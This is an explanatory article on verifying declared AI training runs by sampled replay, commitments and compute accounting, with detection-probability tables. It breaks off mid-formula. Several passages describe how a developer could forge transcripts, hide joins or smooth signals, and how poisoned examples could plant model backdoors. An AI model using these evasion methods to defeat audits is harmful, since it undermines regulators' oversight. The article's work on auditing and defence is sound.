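# Checking declared AI training runs by rerunning them, and what the Chinchilla scaling results say they should cost

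## What an auditor of a training run has to establish

An audit of an AI training run is an outside check on a developer's account of the data, code, settings and amount of computing power it used to make a model. Laws and agreements increasingly attach duties to those facts, but nobody can determine them just by examining the finished model. Watching the data centre does not help much either. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that permitted and forbidden runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, in a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more data.

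### How a model comes out of a training run

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Chinchilla has 70 billion of them. They start out as random values. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word or word fragment from the ones before it, and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions were bad. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch and repeats. In its simplest form, one such gradient step is

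Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η gᵢ

where Wᵢ stands for all the weights before the step, gᵢ for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the nudge. A large run consists of thousands or millions of these steps, and keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks or months.

The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash, and an auditor can use them as reference points in the run. Most large runs use a more elaborate update rule than the one above, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Continuing such a run exactly requires a checkpoint that also includes those averages (the optimizer's state). A single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

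The formula also makes an audit possible, because once the starting weights, the batches, their order and the settings are fixed, it determines the next weights, apart from small rounding differences. Even the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, can be reproduced, because they come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Shavit calls the full record of a run its training transcript, which contains the settings (including the seed), the batches in order, and the series of checkpoints. Rerunning training from a true transcript reproduces the model, at least nearly. Nobody would arrive at the same weights by accident, because even the share of the weights on one chip, rounded to a single bit each, has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values.

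A declaration gives the computing power used in training as a count of FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts, and training compute is the total over the whole run. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second.) Shavit puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. Dividing a FLOP count by that daily figure converts it to chip-days, which are easier to picture. The table gives chip-days for two well-known models and for the two legal thresholds discussed below.

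| Run or legal threshold | Training compute (FLOPs) | H100 chip-days at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.76 × 10^23 | 6,670 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 116,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | about 1,160,000 |

A thousand H100s would need almost four months to reach the EU figure at this ideal speed. Real runs are slower, so they would take longer.

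### The prover, the verifier and the commitment

In the literature on such audits, the prover is the developer or chip owner who has declared a run, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The verifier may be an auditor, a domestic regulator or a foreign government checking whether a treaty partner is complying. Shavit mentions the START treaties as a precedent for the international case. Russia let American inspectors examine randomly selected missiles because it wanted the same certainty about American ones.

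How much checking is enough depends on what kind of prover the verifier expects. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only while still appearing compliant. Developers who openly defy the rules are a matter for sanctions rather than audits. A covert adversary hands over files and answers questions because refusing would count as evidence of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit. The verifier therefore only has to make exposure likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. That can still be difficult. Shavit wants his scheme to hold up against government hackers, and he allows for a prover that would pay double the cost of a run to keep it hidden.

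Both sides also need a way to commit to a record early without revealing it, and they can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change to the file gives a different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint today and hands over the checkpoint itself six months later. If the verifier hashes the file and gets the published string, it knows the developer has not altered the file since publishing the hash. Until the handover, the hash reveals practically nothing about a file as large and unpredictable as a set of weights. The developer needs to add random padding to guessable contents, such as a learning rate, before hashing them, because an outsider could otherwise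 hash every plausible value and look for a match.

A commitment fixes what a record contains but doesn't show that the record is true, since a developer can hash an invented transcript as easily as an honest one. It does prevent the developer from changing the record after seeing the verifier's questions. This matters a good deal in Shavit's scheme, where the developer has to commit before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Verifiers could build up a private collection of tests, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, keeps some of its detection methods secret.

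### Three questions that need separate answers

If a developer declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, a little below the EU threshold, an auditor has to establish whether the run happened as described, whether it complies with the rule, and whether the developer left anything undeclared. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be useless for another.

An auditor has to establish whether the data, code and settings in the transcript really produced these weights. A transcript that does not describe the training behind the weights is a false transcript. The starting point is an obvious place to cheat. Shavit describes a prover that reports one long run as several shorter ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the previous one stopped. Every piece of such a run could stay under 10^25 FLOPs while the total went well over.

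Once the verifier trusts the transcript, it must still check whether the run complied with the rules, because an accurate transcript can show a violation. The work this takes depends on the rule. To check a limit on total compute, the verifier only has to add up the compute used. Shavit also considers rules about whether the training text contains code for exploiting security holes, what share of steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes), and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. A rule can also combine these, for instance by capping a model's test scores only if it went through more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

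Undeclared runs are the hardest of the three to rule out, because an accurate record of one compliant training run contains nothing about a second model trained on other chips. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. To find undeclared runs, an auditor needs evidence about how many chips exist, who owns them and what they were used for.

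### What the law counts, and who does the counting

Compute thresholds have made the declared number of FLOPs legally important. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and it can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The official text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, includes that year's amendments to the Act and keeps the threshold at 10^25.

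In mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). A higher threshold would change which developers have a reason to understate their training compute, but it would not make their figures easier to check.

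California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the count. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still treats which companies to cover as a design question for California's implementation. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks.

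In both the EU and California, developers count their own training compute. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. SB 53 likewise leaves companies to design and disclose their own risk practices. Government bodies then get powers to verify companies' claims, but Ziosi is referring to claims about risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, not FLOP counts.

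Europe no longer depends on self-reporting alone. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers arrived, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It also has little official method to work from. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing providers to a code of practice instead, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025). Tests on a finished model can show what it can do, but they are a poor guide to how many operations went into training it, since better methods produce the same ability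 with less computing.

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories accept four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

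In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their brief also differs from the one discussed here, because they could find every control in good order without reading a training transcript.

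### Why the verifier cannot rerun everything

Shavit gives four reasons why it is unworkable to check a training run by retraining the model from the transcript and comparing the weights, even if training is nearly deterministic.

The first problem is secrecy, because to repeat a run the verifier needs the training data, weights and settings that a developer least wants to share with a regulator, let alone a rival state. The developer can publish hashes of these without revealing them, but whoever reruns the training needs the originals.

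A full rerun takes as much computing as the original, so a verifier responsible for a whole industry would need enough chips to repeat everything the industry trains. Someone has to pay for those chips, and Shavit expects provers to accept an overhead of 1% on their training budget far more readily than one of 20%. He adds that in arms control, the most stringent verification measures may discourage parties from complying.

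Even with unlimited chips, a verifier could not require a rerun to end with exactly the same weights as the original run. Computers round their results, and small hardware-level differences between two repetitions of the same steps affect every later step, so the two runs gradually drift apart. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest prover may be able to exploit.

The remaining obstacle is that the transcript may be false, which a rerun could fail to reveal even if it were free, exact and fully open. Reproducing the weights shows that the transcript can lead to them, but not that the developer followed it. In Shavit's simplest example, a developer presents its trained weights as the random starting values of a run that has not begun, so the weights match with nothing to rerun. More careful forgeries are harder to make, but unlike an ordinary forger, the developer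 knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on disguising it than it spent on the original training.

Two methods give partial answers. In sampled replay, the verifier picks a few segments of the run at random, each stretching from one checkpoint to the next, and reruns them to check that they end close to the recorded result. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, but the verifier still needs some way to compute with the developer's secrets. In a compute comparison, the verifier uses the declared model size and quantity of data to work out how many FLOPs the run should have taken, then compares that with what the developer's chips could have delivered in the time. This requires no retraining and only a handful of figures, but it can catch only false declarations whose figures are inconsistent with one another.

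## Rerunning randomly chosen segments of training

Sampled replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that a developer could show it had trained a model itself and not stolen the weights. The method was also meant to let a model owner check training done on strangers' computers. Neither use involves a regulator, but the procedure needs few changes to work for audits.

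### The replay test

During training, the prover keeps a log. It saves the weights at regular intervals and records, for every step, which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can open it, signs it, and publishes it with a time stamp. The hashes commit the prover to its training data, so it doesn't have to hand over any of that data until the verifier asks for a particular batch.

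The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random numbers of the declared kind, or that they come from an earlier model with a valid log of its own. Then it goes through the segments it has picked. For segment i it does the following:

1. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ₋₁, with the optimizer's state if the run used one. (The index now counts checkpoints, not single steps.)
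2. It fetches the batches that the log lists for this segment and compares their hashes with the logged ones.
3. It runs the logged steps in the logged order, with the logged settings, and arrives at new weights Ŵᵢ.
4. It accepts the segment if the new weights lie close enough to the reported checkpoint Wᵢ:

d(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ) ≤ ε

Here d is a distance between two sets of weights. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The tolerance ε (Jia and colleagues write δ) allows for rounding differences between machines.

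Every replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the verifier can rerun segment 7,000 without running the 6,999 before it. This makes sampling possible. Starting from a checkpoint also leaves little time for rounding differences to build up.

Jia and colleagues choose ε to be larger than the biggest error that an honest replay produces, but smaller than the distance between two models of the same design trained separately on the same data, from different random initial weights and with a different batch order. If ε were as large as that distance, an unrelated model would pass.

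The experiments used ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, two small image-recognition networks, and sets of 50,000 tiny training pictures. Each run made 200 passes through the data at 390 steps per pass, or 78,000 steps. For ResNet-20, replaying one step at a time gave errors of about 0.1% of the reference distance. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave an error of about 96%, almost as large as the distance to an unrelated model. A software mode that removes some of the randomness reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. With one checkpoint per pass, the error stayed well below the reference distance. These results are from 2021, and the networks were small even then. Replays on matching machines can now agree to the last bit.

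A raw distance is hard to interpret, because it depends on the size of the model, the learning rate and the length of the segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a normalized version from later work by Jia's group, which divides the error by how far the weights moved during the segment:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ] < ε

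The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and the denominator is the average of the distances travelled in the replay and in the reported segment. Suppose both end 10 units from the starting checkpoint. If the two endpoints are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.01. If the replay and the reported segment moved at right angles to each other, the endpoints are about 14 apart and the ratio is 1.4. The ratio can't exceed 2, which it reaches when they moved in exactly opposite directions. Since hardware noise is partly random, Choi and colleagues require an honest segment to pass with a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is the rate of false alarms the verifier will tolerate.

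### How many replays are enough

Suppose the prover has falsified a share q of the segments, so that replaying one of them honestly would not lead to the reported checkpoint. One random pick misses the falsified segments with probability 1 − q, and k independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

This formula allows the same segment to be picked twice. A sensible verifier never replays a segment, which makes it slightly more likely to catch a false one. If F out of N segments are false, the chance that all k picks miss them is then (N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with one factor for each pick.

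If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments are false, then q = 0.01, and with k = 300 the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one segment is false, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. The table uses the version of the formula in which no segment is picked twice.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays include one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
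|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | about 295 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

If a fraction q of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 3/q replays for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This holds for a run of any length, as long as the verifier replays only a small part of it. Widespread cheating therefore takes few replays to detect. A prover that mixed undeclared data into every segment, or ran more steps in each than it reported, would fail the first replay. If only one segment is false, the verifier has to replay nearly the whole run to be confident of finding it.

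The share of false segments is a poor guide to how much a developer is hiding. Jia and colleagues describe a forger who has someone else's finished model and no record of its training. The forger trains a fresh model for a while, trains the finished one a little further, and joins the two records. Every segment replays correctly except the one that contains the join. A developer could hide months of undeclared training this way, and replaying 300 randomly chosen segments out of 10,000 would find the join 3% of the time.

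Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that sampled checks could miss the few training examples that can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. They released a model of 1.61 billion parameters (weights) with all its training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, in a form that lets anyone replay any single step and get exactly the published result. No single auditor with ordinary hardware could redo the whole run, so many auditors are to share the steps and cover all of them. This approach suits developers who want to publish everything, which rules out most commercial ones.

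Whether a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on how much the prover stands to lose compared with what it could gain. Cheating has a negative expected value when P times the loss from exposure exceeds (1 − P) times the gain from success. At P = 3%, the loss has to be more than 32 times the gain, while at P = 95% it only has to exceed one nineteenth of the gain. A company that would lose access to a large market might well find a 3% chance of detection too risky, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage might not.

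The formula also assumes that a replay always detects a false segment and never fails an honest one. If a replay detects a false segment only with probability r, then q becomes rq, and at r = ½ the verifier needs about twice as many replays. False alarms are a harder problem because they add up over replays the same way detections do. If one honest segment in 100 fails by chance, 95% of honest provers will fail at least one of 300 replays. Either the false alarm rate has to be nearer one in 10,000, which lowers that figure to 3%, or the verifier has to repeat a failed replay several times before accusing anyone.

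As in Shavit's scheme, the prover must commit before the segments are drawn, or it could falsify only those that nobody will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) advises waiting until all the commitments are in before starting the audit. If the audit starts during training, the prover may notice when and where the verifier is working, even if the chosen segments are secret, and can move its cheating to the parts that seem to get less attention.

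### Using warning signs to choose segments

In the original Proof-of-Learning scheme, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and replays the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data, rather than segments chosen at random. Honest training tends to proceed in small moves, since large ones overshoot, so a join between two unrelated models stands out. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the jump at the join was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, far longer than any honest step. Replaying only the largest step of each pass, 200 steps in all, would have found the jump, whereas 200 randomly chosen steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

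A prover that knows the rule can get around it by taking a few genuine steps at a huge learning rate in every pass. These steps replay perfectly and push the join down the ranking. Jia and colleagues suggest replaying more of the large moves and some randomly chosen ones, and watching the model's performance, which such steps would probably damage.

Choi and colleagues tested the same signal on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which gives 18 segments. In one segment they secretly added data, either 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The weight changes spiked in that segment, and replaying it gave a clearly larger distance than repeating honest training did. They conclude that replaying random segments will catch additions spread over much of the run and that spikes will reveal concentrated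 ones, but that both methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. A prover can also flatten the spike by leaving out some declared data to make room for the undeclared. To catch this, Choi and colleagues rely on statistical tests for missing data, which need little enough compute to run on every segment. Their headline figure of 1.3% of the original training compute covers only these tests and no replays.

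*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of random and guided selection. Its system is for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. The provider, who is the prover here, uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After each step, the provider records hashes of the batch and of the complete training state, together with the loss, the size of the weight update and the learning rate. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing a record later would break the chain. The provider also saves a full checkpoint every five steps. The auditor draws the steps to check only after training has ended and the provider has sealed the records. The full design takes its random numbers from a public service so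 that neither side can influence the draw, but the prototype generated them locally.

The auditor scores each step by how unusual its update size and change in loss are for the run. It treats the top 15% of steps as suspicious and uses about 80% of the replays on them. It draws the steps for the remaining replays at random from all those not yet chosen. To check a step, the auditor replays training from the last checkpoint before it up to that step. Only a failed replay, not a high score, is grounds for rejection.

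In one trial, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and falsified the run in three places: they recorded a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and they skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped there, after replaying 34 steps in 145 seconds. The training had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsifications caught both.

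They then measured how much guidance helps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many steps an auditor must draw to have a 90% chance of including a bad step, and timed complete audits of that many steps.

| Planted deviation | Random: steps drawn, time | Guided: steps drawn, time | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37, 265 s | 12, 135 s | −49% |
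| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20, 189 s | 6, 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37, 265 s | 46, 365 s | +38% |

Guidance helped when the cheating showed up in the signals. None of the skipped updates in the last row landed in the suspicious group, so the auditor used most of its replays in the wrong place. Longer runs on the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. The savings are also a best case, because the number of steps to draw was chosen using the locations of the deviations, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

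Another difficulty is that the provider writes the signals, so it can report a smooth loss and an ordinary update size for a falsified step. The auditor will catch this only if it happens to replay that step. When Xia and colleagues smoothed the signals in this way for a 200-step run with five bad steps, the guided auditor needed 92 draws and the random auditor needed 74. Distances between committed checkpoints are harder to fake because the verifier can compute them itself.

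A verifier should decide how many random replays it needs before it uses any replays to follow up signals, because random picks are the only ones whose chance of success the prover cannot lower by disguising its cheating. If it split 300 replays in ReplayAudit's proportions, 60 would be random, and the guaranteed chance of finding at least one of 100 false segments among 10,000 would drop from 95% to 45%. The split could still be worthwhile for finding large joins, because a few replays of the biggest jumps can find what thousands of random ones would probably miss.

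### Dividing the model as well as the run

Replaying a segment normally requires a machine that can hold the whole model. AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues presented in March 2026, avoids this requirement. It is meant for fine-tuning at a company that won't show its weights to the client, so the replay runs on the company's premises in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the client can trust. Enclaves have too little memory to hold a large model.

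AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of steps, for example four layers over eight steps. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes numbers from the layer below and passes new ones up. During training, gradients then travel back down. If a verifier knows the weights of four neighbouring layers at some step, the numbers that entered them from below and the gradients that came in from above, it can recompute everything that happened inside them without the rest of the model. The company therefore records only the data at the edges of the blocks: the numbers and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the end of each group of steps. It commits to a single hash for each edge that two blocks share, so both blocks must be consistent with the same data.

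The size of the blocks involves a compromise. These are the figures for fine-tuning on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

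The 179 GB in the second row come from about two minutes of training, and at that rate a day of training would produce about 120 terabytes. That rate is tolerable for a brief fine-tuning job but would be hard to sustain over months of training from scratch.

The chance of detection follows the same formula as before, with blocks in place of segments. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the client checks ten, it finds at least one false block about 65% of the time. The chance therefore depends on how many blocks the cheating has to affect. For Llama-3.1-8B in blocks of 4 × 8, Jin and colleagues calculate that a client who checks 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of noticing if the company skipped a quarter of the steps. Tampering with 10% of the weights can fit inside one block, in which case a client who checks half of all blocks has only a 50% chance of noticing.

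Poisoned data lies in between. If the company replaces 10% of the examples and packs them into as few steps as possible, checking 20% of all blocks at random finds them 36% of the time. Making half as many checks, but only on blocks where data enters the model, raises this to 98%. Only the bottom group of layers receives data, which is one block in eight here, so even this smaller number of checks covers most of the blocks that could contain a poisoned example. The company cannot fake this kind of guidance, as it can ReplayAudit's signals, because the guidance is based on where this type of cheating has to happen.

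### The bill for storage and computing

For ordinary replay, the storage needed is the number of checkpoints times the size of each. With T steps in the run and m steps per segment, that makes

storage = (T / m) × (size of weights + size of optimizer state)

For a 70-billion-weight model like Chinchilla, trained with Adam, a checkpoint takes up 840 GB if each weight and each of its two running averages is stored in four bytes. Ten thousand checkpoints need 8.4 petabytes, or 280 hard drives of 30 terabytes. For a model with a trillion weights, the total is 120 petabytes. The verifier can keep one hash per checkpoint instead, which comes to 320 kilobytes if each hash is 32 bytes, and ask for the few checkpoints it wants. For 300 replays, that is up to 600 checkpoints, or about 500 terabytes for the smaller model.

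A prover could save storage space by making the segments longer, but this weakens the audit. Suppose 1% of a run is false, in one unbroken stretch, and the verifier has enough computing power to replay 3% of the run. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, 100 are false and the verifier replays 300, which gives it a 95% chance of replaying at least one false segment. If the run is divided into 100 segments, one is false and the verifier replays three, so the chance falls to 3% for the same amount of computing. If only a single step is false, the chance is 3% whatever the segment length. The scheme of Jia and colleagues has an extreme version of this problem. It replays the largest segment in each pass, so if the prover saves only one checkpoint per pass, the verifier has to repeat the entire run.

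The prover can also commit to many checkpoints but store only some of them. It hashes all 10,000, keeps every tenth, and recomputes a missing one when the verifier asks for it. This cuts storage from 8.4 petabytes to 840 terabytes. AFTUNE has an option of this kind, but it works only if the recomputed checkpoint is bit-for-bit identical to the original, because otherwise its hash will not match.

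Saving checkpoints more often slows training but leaves the auditor fewer steps to replay. Xia and colleagues estimate this tradeoff for ReplayAudit on a 200-step run with ten audited steps. Saving the state after every step would take up 4.8% of the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the auditor would replay ten steps. Saving it every five steps would take 1% and lead to about 28 replayed steps, and saving it every 20 would take 0.24% and lead to about 86. These checkpoints are small because LoRA changes few weights. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slowed training more than saving checkpoints did. In total, the system slowed the 7-billion-parameter model by between 13% and 50%, depending on the length of the texts, and hashing and record-keeping accounted for less than one percentage point of that. The total is still well above the 1% overhead that Shavit uses as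 a yardstick.

The verifier has to redo the computation for whatever share of the run it replays. For Chinchilla, replaying 300 of 10,000 segments takes 3% of 6,670 chip-days, or 200 days on one H100 at peak speed. The same share of a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs takes about 3,500 chip-days. A regulator checking fifty such runs a year would need nearly 500 H100s running continuously at peak speed, and more in practice. Overlapping replays can add to the computation. When ReplayAudit checked every step of a 100-step run, it replayed 395 steps, because it treated each step as a separate job and repeated steps it had already replayed.

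A rerun also needs the right kind of chips in the right place. Loading an 840 GB checkpoint takes the memory of at least eleven H100s, and Choi and colleagues note that a prover may have used equipment that the verifier cannot buy. Rival states would also have to agree on who runs the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists partial reruns among the ways to account for a country's computing, but the reruns would need a data centre that all sides trust not to leak anything, which the paper calls "a tall order".

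Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the verifier to use less hardware. The verifier asks the prover to retrain a chosen segment on the prover's cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together, and then replays only some of the shorter pieces between them. If necessary, it repeats this until the pieces are small enough for its own machines. However, only one in 100 pieces of a false segment may be false, so a verifier that replays only a few will probably miss it, even after choosing the right segment.

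## Testing whether the training record is the true one

When a segment passes its replay, the verifier learns that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer actually used them. Choi and colleagues therefore require a training transcript to be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if training on the declared data produces the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the developer could not have found a second valid transcript, with different data, that leads to the same final weights.

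Replay tests only whether a record is faithful. In Shavit's example, finished weights are presented as random starting values, and the record is faithful but false. To rule out such records, the verifier has to restrict which runs it accepts, using restrictions that a prover would find very hard to meet without training as declared.

The verifier must also check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) concede in *SciCheck* that their replay protocol lacks this check, so a prover could commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another. Adding it takes almost no compute. The verifier compares the hash of each segment's final weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and the hash of the last segment's final weights with that of the submitted model.

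### Two definitions that ask for more than Proof-of-Learning

Shavit calls the problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution has two parts, a procedure R that the prover follows to train and report, and a procedure V that the verifier runs on the transcript. V must accept a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. Shavit counts a transcript as false only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount, so trivial errors don't matter. The solution is "J-efficient" if V takes at most J time. It is "F-hard" if it takes at least F time to turn a true transcript into a false one that V accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂. A good solution has a small J and a very large F.

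Choi and colleagues define a version called Proof-of-Training-Data, which covers the data but not the other settings. The verifier must accept an honest transcript with high probability and reject any transcript with the wrong data, whatever feasible method the prover used to make it. Read literally, this includes a transcript with one altered example, which no test using much less compute than a full rerun could be sure to catch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and concentrate on transcripts that misstate a substantial share of the data.

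Both problems are harder than Proof-of-Learning, which only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than the training did. A thief who wants to claim someone else's model usually lacks its true training history, and gains nothing from a forgery that takes as much compute as training a model. A developer hiding its own run has the true history and could still benefit from a forgery that takes that much compute. Published attacks have shown that even a forger with the thief's limits can defeat the original Proof-of-Learning scheme. No method for either of the harder problems has been proven secure, and Choi and colleagues describe their own methods as heuristics.

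However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier who can account for all the prover's chips can also limit the computing available for a forgery. This would bring the problem closer to the one Proof-of-Learning addresses.

### Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data

A prover that can choose any starting weights could pick convenient ones, such as those of an already trained model. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a publicly known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier runs the generator itself and compares the result with the first checkpoint. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion different starts, so there is practically no chance that any of them resembles a trained model.

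Shavit also suggests that the prover commit to its settings and batches when training begins. At that point nobody knows which weights the run will pass through, so the prover cannot tailor the batches to them.

Choi and colleagues combine the two ideas by calculating the seed from the data:

s = H( H(x₁) ∘ H(x₂) ∘ … ∘ H(xₙ) ∘ r )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The prover picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order are held out of training for the tests below.

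Changing a single letter in one document changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the training data. A prover that swaps the document after training therefore needs a transcript with the data in a completely different order, and its real checkpoints will not match that transcript. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes alone.

This defence assumes that two different starts will not lead to the same finished model. In simple linear regression they do, because training always ends at the same best solution. Choi and colleagues argue informally that large neural networks behave differently. Rearranging the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of b units has b! equivalent arrangements. For 1,000 units, that number has more than 2,500 digits. Training from a rearranged start produces the same result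 rearranged, so a run has a vast number of possible endpoints, and a random start is unlikely to lead to a particular one. The argument requires the arrangements to lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues assume but do not prove.

### Looking for traces of the declared data

A prescribed order is useful only if the verifier can tell whether the prover followed it. The verifier can check a few segments by replaying them. For the rest, Choi and colleagues start with two checks that take little compute. They measure the size of the weight changes between checkpoints, as before, and the loss on held-out text, which should change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. If either jumps suddenly, the verifier has reason to replay that segment.

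Their third check uses memorization. A language model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never processed, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example x and a checkpoint W, they measure the advantage as

M(x, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on x)

with both losses calculated at W. The memorization delta is the change in M over segment i:

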